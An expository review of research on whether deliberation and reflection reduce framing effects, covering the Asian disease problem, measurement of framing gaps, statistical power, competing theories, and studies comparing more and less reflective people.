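# Whether deliberation and reflection reduce framing effects

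## What a framing effect is and how it is measured

A framing effect is a change in people's choices or opinions that comes from how an issue is worded or which side of it a message stresses. For example, a shopper may like beef described as 80% lean but pass over the same beef described as 20% fat. Researchers have tested in many ways whether such effects come from haste, and whether people avoid them by thinking harder, giving reasons or talking the matter over. Their results conflict, in good part because of how they measured the effects.

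The standard test case is the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. The programmes' outcomes were described as lives saved to one group of 152 students and as lives lost to another group of 155.

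| | Gain wording | Loss wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure programme | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die | 200 live, 400 die |
| Risky programme | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 1/3 chance that all live, 2/3 chance that all die |
| Share choosing the sure programme | 72% | 22% | |

The outcomes match because anyone not saved dies, so saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 dead. Under both wordings, the risky programme saves an average of 200 people (a third of 600), the same number as the sure programme. A preference between the two programmes therefore reflects an attitude to risk, and that attitude reversed when the wording changed. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

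A cautious person can reasonably choose the sure programme, and a bold one the gamble. But a person who switches between them when only the description changes breaks a rule that economists and psychologists call description invariance, under which the same options should get the same choice however they are described. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) contains the standard statement of the rule. If a person would, on reflection, accept two descriptions as the same problem, the two should lead that person to the same choice even without reflection. Reflection therefore determines which descriptions count as equivalent, but whether it also changes what people choose is an empirical question. Dual-process theory, which holds that slower deliberation may correct a fast intuitive answer, gives some reason to expect that it does.

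Noticing an inconsistency is also easier than resolving it. In another of the 1981 problems, students chose between a sure gain and a gamble, and also between a sure loss and a gamble. Most of them (73%) picked a pair of options that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Almost nobody picked the pair that gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. When the experimenters showed the combined odds to a different group, all 86 people chose the better pair. The disease problem has no such right answer for people to find by thinking, and Tversky and Kahneman conceded that it is not obvious which of the two preferences a person should give up. They wrote that people are normally unaware of the other wording, would want their choices not to depend on it, and often do not know how to resolve the inconsistency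 when they notice it.

### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

The disease problem is a case of equivalence framing, in which the two versions are worded differently but logically equivalent. Much political research studies a looser kind, which Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes as emphasis framing, in which a speaker stresses some relevant considerations over others.

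*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports a well-known framing experiment in which participants watched one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. Viewers of the free-speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. The stories affected tolerance by changing how much importance viewers gave to public order.

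Only equivalence framing tests consistency directly. Suppose someone supports an economic programme when told it will bring 95% employment, but opposes it when told it will bring 5% unemployment. As Druckman points out, nobody can tell from those answers whether the person favours the programme, and it would be absurd to explain them by saying that the person has come to care more about the 5% than about the 95%. A viewer who turns against the Klan rally after a story about public order can give that kind of explanation, because safety is a real consideration and the story led the viewer to give it more weight. Such viewers may be open to manipulation by whoever picks the stories, but their views are not inconsistent.

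Reflection therefore has a different job in the two cases. With equivalent wordings, a smaller effect means more consistent choices. With emphasis frames it means only that the choice of story mattered less, and someone would have to argue separately that the resulting opinions were better ones. (The line is less clean than it looks, since some researchers, among them Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, hold that different wordings usually communicate different information.)

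### The framing gap

The usual measure for problems like the disease problem is the framing gap, the difference between two shares:

framing gap = P(sure | gain) − P(sure | loss)

P(sure | gain) and P(sure | loss) are the shares of people who choose the sure option under the gain and loss wordings. The 1981 figures give a gap of 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points, and Druckman's replication with 105 students gave 68 − 24 = 44. Both gaps are unusually large. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports averages of 63% and 41% across more than 40 studies of similar problems, a gap of 22 points. It also reports a gap of about 26 points in a later project that systematically varied the stakes, probabilities and layout. A gap of zero means that the wording made no difference on balance, and a negative gap means that more people chose the sure option under the loss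 wording, the reverse of the expected effect.

A gap can exist even if the majority choice doesn't reverse. In an example from Kühberger, 10 of 30 people choose the sure option under the gain wording and 3 of 30 choose it under the loss wording. That is a gap of 23 percentage points, although most people in both groups gamble.

The gap compares groups, so it doesn't show exactly how many individuals the wording would sway. Let *a* be the share of people who would take the sure option under the gain wording and gamble under the loss wording, and *b* the share who would do the opposite. People who would answer the same way both times add equally to both percentages, so the gap equals *a* − *b*. In the 1981 data, the gap is 50 points and *b* can be anything from 0 to 22%, so the wording would have swayed between 50% and 72% of the students in the expected direction. The data can't narrow this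 range because no student answered both versions.

Some researchers score individuals anyway. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, gave each participant one wording and tried to predict "frame-consistent" choices, meaning the sure option after a gain wording or the gamble after a loss wording. With groups of equal size, the frame-consistent share is (1 + gap)/2. This share would be 50% even if wording had no effect, so a gap of 50 points, which gives 75%, does not mean that the frame swayed three quarters of people. Wyszynski and Diederich (2023), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, suggest that such differences in scoring and design may explain why studies of thinking style and framing disagree.

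### One wording or both

In a single-frame (between-subjects) design, each person sees one wording, and the researcher compares the groups that saw different wordings. Reflection reduces framing in this design if the gap between the groups is smaller among people who reflect. For example, if 63% and 41% choose the sure option under the two wordings without reflection, and 58% and 47% choose it with reflection, the gap falls from 22 points to 11. This comparison of two differences can't show that any individual was inconsistent, because no one sees both wordings.

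In a both-frames (within-subjects) design, each person answers both wordings, and the researcher scores whether the two answers agree. In this design, the claim that reflection reduces framing effects means that people who reflect switch answers between wordings less often.

The results may differ because a person who sees the second wording may recognise the first one in it. Someone who gives matching answers may never have been swayed by the wording, or may have noticed that the two versions were equivalent and repeated the earlier answer to be consistent. The score is the same in either case. Reflection could make people much better at noticing the equivalence without reducing the effect of a single wording. LeBoeuf and Shafir's comparison of more and less reflective people rests on this possibility. It also matters in practice, because a patient reading a leaflet or a voter watching the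 news often sees only one wording.

An experiment can compare responses to different wordings both between participants and within them. *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling* reports a study in which each participant completed several trials. The researchers first analysed only the opening trial, when participants had not yet seen another wording, and then analysed all the trials together. On the opening trial, 38% gambled under the gain wording and 60% under the loss wording. The sure option was therefore chosen by 62% under the gain wording and 40% under the loss wording, a gap of 22 percentage points.

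### Why null results are common

Single-frame studies are at a statistical disadvantage for testing whether reflection shrinks the framing effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) gives the calculation.

Start with a plain study of the gap. Half of *N* people read each wording, and σ is the standard deviation of individual answers within a group. The gap is a difference between two averages of *N*/2 people each, so its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is

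√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

Now divide the same *N* people into four equal cells, with gain or loss wording and with or without reflection. The quantity of interest is the gap without reflection minus the gap with it. That involves four averages of *N*/4 people each, and the standard error becomes

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

The chance error has doubled. If reflection halves the gap, the effect to detect is also half the size of the original gap, so the ratio of effect to error falls to a quarter of what it was. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so restoring the ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people as a two-group study of the full gap. Gelman uses a different baseline, the average effect across both kinds of people, and the factor changes with the baseline and with the size of the reduction.

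For a choice between two options that attract similar numbers, σ is about 0.5. A study then needs about 160 people to have 80% power (a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result) to detect a gap of 22 points. It needs about 2,600 people to have the same power to detect that reflection cuts the gap to 11 points. With 160 people, the four-cell study has only about 10% power, and the observed reduction would have to be roughly 31 points to reach significance, which is more than the entire 22-point gap. In Gelman's simulation, studies that reach significance at this level of power overstate the true effect more than threefold on average.

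Larger reductions take fewer participants to detect. In a 2014 post on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn calculated that showing the complete removal of an effect takes four times the total sample of the original two-group study, and showing a 70% reduction takes eight times. Fewer than 100 participants were enough in the study of gain probabilities above, but the difference there was larger than almost anyone expects from a few minutes of reflection. The opening-trial gap was 50 points when the probability of gain was high and −4 when it was low.

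Few psychologists recruit enough participants to detect subtler differences. Sommet and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, examined 159 recent studies from influential psychology journals and found a median power of 18% to detect such differences at their typical size. A non-significant result from a small single-frame study is therefore weak evidence that reflection does nothing. Simonsohn also describes the opposite error, in which researchers find a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other, then claim that the groups differ without testing the difference. A framing effect may be significant among hurried people and non-significant among careful people even when its size differs very little between them.

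Both-frames studies largely avoid this problem because each person gets a switching score, and the researcher only has to compare the average scores of two groups. About 350 people would be enough to detect the fall from 22 points to 11 if nobody switched against the direction of the frame, but random switching would raise that number. Both-frames studies are therefore better able to detect an effect of reflection, though the effect is harder to interpret for the reasons above.

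### What counts as reflection

Many studies treat reflection as a trait. Need for cognition is a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. The cognitive reflection test measures the habit of checking intuitions, using a few problems whose tempting first answer is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, though ten comes to mind first. Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities, and some researchers, such as Mandel and Kapler, ask people to rate their own. These measures are not interchangeable, because a person can enjoy effortful thinking and still be bad with numbers. Experimenters also cannot randomly assign traits, so if reflective people show a smaller framing gap, their schooling or their familiarity with such puzzles may be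 the cause.

Researchers can also instruct participants to reflect, by asking them to take their time or to write down their reasons before choosing. Randomly assigning who gets the instruction keeps differences in background from biasing the comparison. But participants may not follow the instruction, and the reasons they write down may be the ones the problem's wording suggested to them.

A conversation can also introduce information from the other person. A friend may mention the 400 deaths that the gain wording leaves out. If the framing gap shrinks after a discussion, the cause may be new information more than harder thinking. The discussion could just as well widen the gap if everyone in it has read the same wording.

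This problem is sharper in conversation with an AI system. A reflection agent is an AI system that asks questions to help a person think instead of giving answers. It still has to word its questions, and any wording stresses some considerations over others. Do its questions protect people from the system's own framing, or only change when that framing affects them?

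## What theories predict about thinking harder

Whether thinking harder should reduce framing effects depends on what causes them. More thought should reduce them if the wording triggers a hasty answer, but not if the wording carries real information, because a careful person then has reason to respond to it.

### Dual-process theory

The usual explanation of the hasty answer is prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of choice under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Taking the square root as a rough stand-in for that diminishing value gives these figures:

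| | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | √200 ≈ 14.1 | 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2 |
| Loss wording | −√400 = −20 | −2/3 × √600 ≈ −16.3 |

People value the sure programme more under the gain wording and the gamble more under the loss wording. On this view, Sher and McKenzie write in *Framing Effects*, the printed wording is a public tool for influencing a reader's private reference point.

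Dual-process theory adds that deliberation may replace this first answer. Suppose that people who replace it choose on grounds unrelated to the wording. Their own gap is then zero, and the gap in the whole group is

gap = (1 − *s*) × *g*

where *g* is the gap among people who keep their first answer and *s* is the share who replace it. An instruction to reflect that raised *s* from 0.2 to 0.6 would halve the gap.

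But thinking longer raises *s* only if it reveals a problem with the first answer. It does in the bat-and-ball problem, because a ten-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together, not $1.10. Checking the gain version of the disease problem reveals no such error, since the statement about 200 survivors is true and the two programmes have the same average outcome. To avoid being influenced by the wording, the person has to restate the problem as deaths, notice that the gamble now looks better, and settle on an attitude to risk that depends on neither description. Someone who only notices that the averages are equal, and then chooses by feel, will still show the full framing effect. Dual-process theory therefore gives a firmer prediction for studies that show each person both frames, where the second frame is already the restatement, than for studies that show only one.

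Kahneman and Tversky expected reconsideration to do little to reduce framing effects. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, quote a 1984 passage in which the two reported that the effect survives even when the same people answer both versions within minutes. Respondents who reread the problems still felt the influence of each wording. Framing effects, they wrote, "resemble perceptual illusions more than computational errors". A person who has measured two lines can report that they are equal while one still looks longer. Deliberation might likewise change the answer people give without changing how attractive each option feels.

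### Query theory

Query theory attributes framing effects to the order in which people recall reasons. Someone facing the disease problem asks, in effect, "why take the sure programme?" and "why gamble?", one after the other, and the wording influences which question comes first. The first question gets the fuller answer, because reasons already in mind make opposing ones harder to recall. Consistent with this, *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (Wall, Crookes and colleagues, 2020) reports that people given the gain wording listed arguments for the sure option earlier and more often than people given the loss wording.

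Query theory does not attribute framing effects to haste, so slowing down may not reduce them. Suppose a person reads the gain wording and thinks of three reasons for the sure programme and one for the gamble. If the next four reasons come in the same proportion, the total is six to two, and the person may feel surer. The framing effect would shrink if the person ran out of reasons for the sure programme first and the later reasons favoured the gamble. The theory does not specify how quickly early reasons stop crowding out opposing ones, so its prediction about longer thinking is imprecise.

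The theory makes a much more specific prediction about the order in which people think of reasons. If people who read the gain wording have to list reasons for the gamble first, more of them should gamble, even with no extra time. Asking people to write down their reasons and asking them to start with reasons for the other option are both instructions to reflect, but the theory predicts that only the second will reliably weaken the framing effect.

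### Path dependence

Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use logic to formalize the idea that order matters. In their model, a person settles a series of propositions one at a time, ending with the choice itself. The person's initial disposition on each proposition is the judgement he or she would make on it in isolation. The decision path is the order in which the propositions come up.

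At each step, the person checks whether the propositions accepted so far logically entail the new one or its negation. If so, the person accepts whichever is entailed, even against their initial disposition. Otherwise, the person follows that disposition. Gold and List call this the modus ponens rule.

A person's dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about a proposition Q if one consistent set of things the person would accept entails Q, and another consistent set entails not-Q. Gold and List's example has three propositions: P, "if P then Q", and not-Q. Applied to the Klan rally, they might be:

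- The rally is peaceful speech. (P)
- If the rally is peaceful speech, the city should permit it. (If P then Q)
- The city should not permit the rally. (Not-Q)

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Someone inclined to accept each of them will reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they consider them.

| Order | What gives way | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
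| P, then "if P then Q", then Q | The inclination to forbid the rally | Permit |
| Not-Q, then P, then "if P then Q" | The principle about peaceful speech | Forbid |
| Not-Q, then "if P then Q", then P | The belief that the rally is peaceful speech | Forbid |

In the last row, the person changes a factual belief to fit a judgement about what the city should do. Gold and List leave open how often people do this.

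Their central theorem is that the verdict on a proposition Q can depend on the path if and only if the person's dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about Q, meaning that one set of them entails Q and another entails not-Q. Given such an inconsistency, a person who begins with the first set has to accept Q, and one who begins with the second has to reject it. Conversely, if one path leads to Q and another to not-Q, the dispositions that the person followed along each path form the two conflicting sets. A framing effect also requires that two presentations of the problem actually lead the person down two such paths, which is an empirical question.

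In the disease problem, Gold and List suggest, the gain wording starts this chain:

1. The sure programme certainly saves some people.
2. The gamble risks saving nobody.
3. It is not worth risking that nobody is saved.
4. So the sure programme is better.

The loss wording starts another:

1. The sure programme certainly condemns some people to death.
2. The gamble offers a chance that nobody dies.
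3. It is unacceptable to condemn people to certain death.
4. So the gamble is better.

A person can be disposed to accept all six premises. The four factual ones are true, and the two principles conflict only in cases like this one. Because each chain of reasoning stops at a verdict, the person may never consider the other half of the premises.

Thinking for longer would extend the chain. Suppose someone reads the gain wording, chooses the sure programme and keeps thinking. They can accept the facts about deaths, which are consistent with everything they have accepted so far. But together with those facts, the principle against condemning people to certain death would require the gamble. Under the modus ponens rule, the person therefore rejects the principle, so the extra thought leaves the choice unchanged and removes an objection to it. Gold and List also mention an opposite rule, modus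 tollens, under which the person keeps the new conviction and revises an earlier one, so the same extra thought could overturn the choice. The model makes no single prediction unless we know which rule people follow.

Under either rule, a person who compared the two principles before choosing, and gave one up, would reach the same verdict whichever principle came to mind first. This is hard to do because it means working out what many combinations of convictions jointly imply, and the convictions don't flatly contradict each other in a way that would be easy to spot. Having already answered the problem once doesn't guarantee a consistent answer either. In the model, someone who already prefers the sure programme can still choose the gamble if the loss wording brings the deaths to mind before the earlier verdict. When a study shows people both frames, the consistency of their answers may therefore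 depend on whether they remember their first answer early enough.

### Frames as information

Sher and McKenzie (2008), in *Framing effects and rationality*, question whether the two wordings really tell people the same thing. Speakers do not pick their words at random. Let C be some background fact that matters to the listener, and suppose speakers use wording A more often when C is true:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

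If the only alternative is wording B, it follows from Bayes' theorem that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

so a listener should think C more likely after hearing A than after hearing B. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent without being, in Sher and McKenzie's term, information equivalent.

They tested this with dice that had either one black side and five white, or the reverse. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% reported the number of black outcomes if black was the rare colour on the die, but only 36% did so if it was the common one. For a listener who knows that the result was three of each and thinks the two dice equally likely, a report of the black outcomes makes the chance that black is the rare colour 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. A report of the white outcomes makes it 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or about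 21%. Similarly, a doctor who talks about a treatment's survival rate gives some evidence that more patients survive than usual.

On this account, more thought should preserve or strengthen the effect, because careful listeners are better at drawing the inference. The effect should disappear when people already know what they would have inferred from the wording. Sher and McKenzie describe something close to this in research on hypothesis testing, where people's views on which evidence best supported a rule changed with the rule's phrasing. The phrasing is normally a clue to which events are rare. When the experimenters used familiar topics and reminded people which events were rare, the phrasing made almost no difference.

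Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, examined whether skill at reading such hints and reflectiveness predict whose judgments follow the wording. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" sounds egalitarian but makes boys the standard of comparison. In the study, 597 American adults read a report containing either that kind of sentence or its reverse, then said which group was naturally more skilled. They also took a test of how well they picked up the implication in sentences about invented groups. People whose answer followed the wording averaged 80% on that test, against 70% for the others. Need for cognition and cognitive reflection scores did not predict who followed the wording. This result does not fit easily with a simple dual-process account, though the study is correlational and concerns stereotypes, not risk.

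Holmes and colleagues also found that attention to the wording can weaken a frame. Among people who cited the comparison sentences as an influence on their judgement, the wording raised or lowered the share choosing boys by 22 points (29% versus 51%), compared with 42 points among the rest (35% versus 77%). Citing the sentences was associated with a smaller effect only when the sentences touched on a stereotype. The likely explanation is that some people understood the implication and rejected it because they had a reason to.

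It is unclear how far any of this applies to the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie showed people both programmes in full and asked them to describe each to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most people described the gamble in mixed terms, mentioning both people saved and people dying, whereas the standard problem puts both programmes in the same terms. Applying the finding to that problem would require evidence that wording both programmes the same way hints at one over the other. In 2025 McKenzie and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown this.

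### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel argued that people understand the two versions of the disease problem to have different literal meanings. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the sure programme saves between 200 and 600 people. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, it saves between 0 and 200. The gamble saves 200 on average in both cases. It is then sensible to choose the sure programme in the first case and the gamble in the second, and thinking harder gives people no reason to choose differently unless it changes how they read the numbers.

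Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure programme under the gain version and 26% under the loss version, a gap of 32 points. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, a gap of 16 points. In another experiment, he asked people how they had understood the number. Most said "at least", and those who said "exactly" showed no framing effect.

The gap halved in the first experiment, but with about 38 people in each group the reduction was no larger than its standard error. In *Exactly*, a reply to an advance version of Mandel's paper, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect with "exactly" in place. They added that their colleague Simonsohn used the word in a yearly classroom version. Of his latest 250 students, 63% chose the sure programme under the gain wording and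 25% under the loss wording, a gap of 38 points, though they had been given no reason to think the numbers were minimums. Mandel's finding about people who said "exactly" is weaker evidence, since they sorted themselves into that group and may have differed in other ways. McKenzie and colleagues also doubt that people read sums of money in gambles as minimums, yet framing effects occur there too.

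In a related study, Kühberger (1995) spelled out the sure option, saying that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, and the framing effect disappeared. This result is harder to interpret because the fuller wording both rules out the "at least 200" reading and mentions the deaths to people who would otherwise have read only about survivors. Query theory and the path-dependence model would predict a smaller gap from the mention of deaths alone.

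### Frames as reasons

Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, argues that some framing effects can be rational even in people who know that both descriptions refer to the same thing. His example is Macbeth, who prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty. Each description brings out a real consideration, loyalty in one case and ambition in the other. Macbeth already knows that taking the throne means murdering the king, so pointing this out would not change his mind.

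One reply is that Macbeth has to act once, and the act will be both brave and murderous whatever he calls it. If he weighed the two features together, his preference would no longer depend on the description. Bermúdez's argument is more persuasive about the earlier stage, when trying out several descriptions helps a person find the considerations to weigh. It gives little support to choices in the disease problem, which Bermúdez treats as a simpler case where the frame just primes a response. McKenzie and colleagues note that it would take much more work to show that any particular framing effect reflects the flexible thinking he describes.

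Their own defence relies on a weaker claim, that a rational person need not rank every pair of options. Someone torn between saving some people for certain and refusing to condemn anyone may have no preference between the programmes. This differs from indifference. An indifferent person would choose the sure programme if it saved one more life, but someone who is torn might still have no preference. If the wording then determines the choice, neither choice is a mistake by the person's own standards, and the person may find nothing to correct by thinking further.

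Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people want to correct framing effects in their own answers, but the evidence is mixed. Of the people who switched answers on the disease problem in Frisch's 1993 experiments, 69% in one and 47% in the other said the two versions deserved the same treatment. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate the leanness of ground beef described as 85% lean and again as 15% fat, and 45% gave different ratings. When shown the two descriptions side by side, only 15% of participants changed any rating. Another 2% did after reading one argument for consistency and one against. On the disease problem, similar arguments hardly affected how reasonable people thought it was to answer the versions differently, though these results cover only the 53% who passed a comprehension question. The opposing arguments may also have cancelled out. Still, people who don't regard their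 inconsistency as an error can't be expected to correct it when prompted to reflect.

The table shows what would distinguish these accounts. It includes fuzzy-trace theory, according to which experienced adults rely mainly on the simple gist of a problem.

| Account | Effect of more thinking on the gap | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-process theory | Shrinks it, if people restate the problem for themselves | People who deliberate and restate the problem show the full gap |
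| Query theory | Little change or a wider gap, unless the order of reasons changes | Reversing the order of reasons makes no difference |
| Path dependence | Depends on whether people defend earlier commitments or revise them | People with no conflict among their convictions still show the gap |
| Information leakage | Preserves or widens it | The gap stays the same when people know that a coin toss chose the wording |
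| "At least" reading | No change while people read the numbers as minimums | The gap stays the same when people take the numbers as exact |
| Frames as reasons | Can leave it in place even when people see the equivalence | The gap closes once people weigh both sets of reasons together |
| Fuzzy-trace theory | Little change while people rely on gist | Experienced adults who rely on gist show no gap |

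## Comparing more and less reflective people

If haste causes framing effects, more reflective people should show smaller ones. By the late 1990s many psychologists considered this settled, though the evidence came from a few studies that used one or two problems each. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) tested it more thoroughly in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*. One study gave students seven problems, each in a single frame, and another gave students two problems in both frames. The more reflective students showed smaller framing effects only when they saw both frames.

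### When people see one wording

In the first study, 365 Princeton undergraduates each answered several of the seven problems, seeing only one wording of each. Half also had to give a brief reason for each choice. Afterwards, all the students rated 18 statements about effortful thinking, and these ratings were used to calculate each student's need-for-cognition score.

The wording changed the answers to every problem. Five of the problems asked for a choice:

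| Problem | Answer counted | Share giving it under each wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | Sure programme | 72% (lives saved), 32% (lives lost) | 40 points |
| $400 for certain, or an even chance of $300 or $500 | The certain $400 | 72% (as gains), 43% (as losses) | 29 points |
| Cancer treatment | Radiation over surgery | 51% (death rates), 27% (survival rates) | 24 points |
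| A $20 theatre ticket | Buying a ticket | 83% (after losing a $20 bill), 63% (after losing a $20 ticket) | 20 points |
| An election | Voting for Carl | 57% (Carl represents the status quo), 39% (the opponent does) | 18 points |

The other two problems asked about fairness. For instance, students thought a fall in workers' real wages less fair when it took the form of a pay cut than when it took the form of a pay rise smaller than inflation. (The ticket and election problems change slightly more than the description, as LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge.)

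On average, 63% of a student's answers went in the direction favored by the wording they had read, which is equivalent to a framing gap of about 26 points. The correlation between students' individual percentages and their need for cognition was practically zero (0.02).

Null results from small single-frame studies mean little, but this one is more informative, because the students gave about 2,000 answers between them. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.08 to 0.12. The published statistics also imply that individual framing scores had a standard deviation of about 0.22. The average need-for-cognition scores of the upper and lower halves of a group typically lie about 1.6 standard deviations apart. So even at the favourable end of the interval, the more reflective half would have had a framing score lower by only

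0.08 × 1.6 × 0.22 ≈ 0.03

which corresponds to a gap about 6 points smaller. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but it is very unlikely that need for cognition halved the average gap of 26 points.

Giving reasons did not generally reduce framing effects either. On six of the seven problems, the framing effect did not differ significantly between students who gave reasons and students who didn't. On the seventh, the cancer problem, the effect was larger among those who gave reasons. In the election problem, giving reasons appeared to strengthen framing among students low in need for cognition and weaken it among those high in it, but this pattern fell short of significance. Both results are weak evidence, because there were three possible interactions involving the wording on each of seven problems, and about one of those 21 tests would be significant by chance.

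The instruction to give reasons was also mild. Students read a single sentence requesting both their preferred option and their rationale. They could easily have chosen first and then looked for a justification, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of instructions to list reasons before choosing.

### When people see both wordings

In the second study, 292 Princeton undergraduates answered both wordings of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, and both wordings of the election problem, about 25 minutes apart. They did unrelated tasks in between. The researchers changed the names of the programmes and candidates so that repeated names would not give the problems away. This time the more reflective students did better:

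| Students who chose the same option both times | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 65% | 79% |
| Election problem | 56% | 68% |
| Both problems | 33% | 52% |

All three differences were statistically significant. They also count against the objections that the first study's questionnaire might not measure anything relevant to these choices, or that Princeton students might be too similar for it to matter.

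Students high and low in need for cognition gave similar first answers. On the disease problem, 75% of the students who began with the gain wording chose the sure programme, compared with 43% of those who began with the loss wording. This 32-point gap did not differ significantly between the two groups, and neither did the 16-point gap on the election problem. This comparison is weak evidence by itself. With fewer than 300 students across four conditions, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' gaps is about 11 points, so the researchers would probably have missed an effect half as large in one group as in the other. The result carries more weight because it agrees with the first study, which was more precise.

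Reflective students can be more consistent than less reflective students even if the first wording influences both groups equally. Suppose one student reads the gain wording and chooses the sure programme. Fifty minutes later, the student recognises the problem in the loss wording and chooses the sure programme again. Another student starts with the loss wording, gambles, recognises the problem in the gain wording and gambles again. Both are consistent, but they have made opposite choices because they started with different wordings.

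The published percentages make it possible to estimate how much this happened. On the disease problem, 28% of students switched between the two wordings, and three quarters of the switches went in the expected direction. That is 21% of students switching with the frame and 7% against it, a gap of 14 points across all the answers. Since half the students started with each wording, 14 is the average of the gap on the first answers and the gap on the second:

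(32 + second gap)/2 = 14

The gap on the second answers was therefore about −4 points. If the students had not seen the first wording, it would have been about 32 again. If they had all repeated their first choice, it would have been −32, because the group now reading the loss wording had mostly chosen the sure programme the first time. The actual gap was near the middle, as if the new wording and the earlier answer had roughly equal influence. The election problem gave a similar result, with a gap of 16 points on the first answers and about −5 on the second. In both problems, the framing effect seems to disappear if only the second answers are counted, because part of it carried over from the earlier wording.

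The same arithmetic shows how much a both-frames score can exaggerate the benefit of reflection. The proportion of switches that matched the frame did not differ significantly between the two groups of students. If it was 75% in both, the gap across all answers to the disease problem was about 17 points for students low in need for cognition and 10 for those high in it. The reflective students appear about 40% less susceptible, though the researchers found no difference in how the first wording affected the two groups.

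This kind of consistency gives an advantage to whoever describes the problem first. It would be different if people who noticed that the two descriptions were equivalent reconsidered their original choice, but researchers can't tell whether people wanted to do so from a score of whether their two answers match.

### Other studies of thinking style

Some of the apparent conflict between other studies disappears when they are sorted by design. In 1998, Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported that people who avoided framing effects had greater cognitive ability. As LeBoeuf and Shafir point out, those participants saw both frames, and the report did not say whether ability reduced the influence of the first frame. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West reported seven studies in which many classic biases, including framing effects,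 were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* notes that this near-independence from intelligence holds for between-subjects designs, in which each participant sees only one frame. The two sets of results are compatible if ability mainly helps people recognise a problem they have already answered.

If reflective people are more consistent because they recognise the second version of a problem, they should lose their advantage when that version is hard to recognise. Levin and colleagues reported something like this in 2002. When they left a week between the two frames, need for cognition was unrelated to whether people answered consistently.

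Kakinohana and Pilati (2023) found a similar result in *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*. They asked 409 Brazilian adults which of two cars to replace. One question gave fuel use as distance per unit of fuel, and the other as fuel per 100 kilometres. The first format is misleading because going from 5 to 6 kilometres per litre sounds like a smaller improvement than going from 15 to 20, but it saves more fuel over 100 kilometres (3.3 litres instead of 1.7). Each person answered one question in litres and one in cubic metres, so the second did not look like a repeat of the first. The format had a large effect on answers, but the size of that effect had a correlation of only 0.04 with need for cognition.

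These studies fit the recognition account but don't prove it, because they differ from LeBoeuf and Shafir's study in their problems and participants as well as in how recognisable the second version was. The fuel question also has a right answer, unlike the disease problem. A better test would randomly assign people to see the second wording after an hour or after a week, and check whether reflective people's advantage is smaller after a week.

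Some single-frame studies did find that more reflective people were less susceptible to framing. In 1996 Smith and Levin gave each participant one of two problems, in only one wording, and found a framing effect among people low in need for cognition but not among those high in it. According to LeBoeuf and Shafir, this study had fewer participants than theirs, and the high scorers still showed a non-significant trend in the usual direction. The two groups may not really have differed, so LeBoeuf and Shafir's study, which was larger and tested more framing problems, is a better guide.

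According to Mandel and Kapler's summary of a 2004 single-frame study by Simon, Fagley and Halleran, a high need for cognition reduced framing effects only among people who also rated themselves as good at maths or who thought deeply about the problem. This is plausible, since someone who enjoys thinking may still lack the skill to convert 200 saved into 400 dead. But each extra condition divides the sample into smaller groups, which makes a chance difference easier to mistake for a real one.

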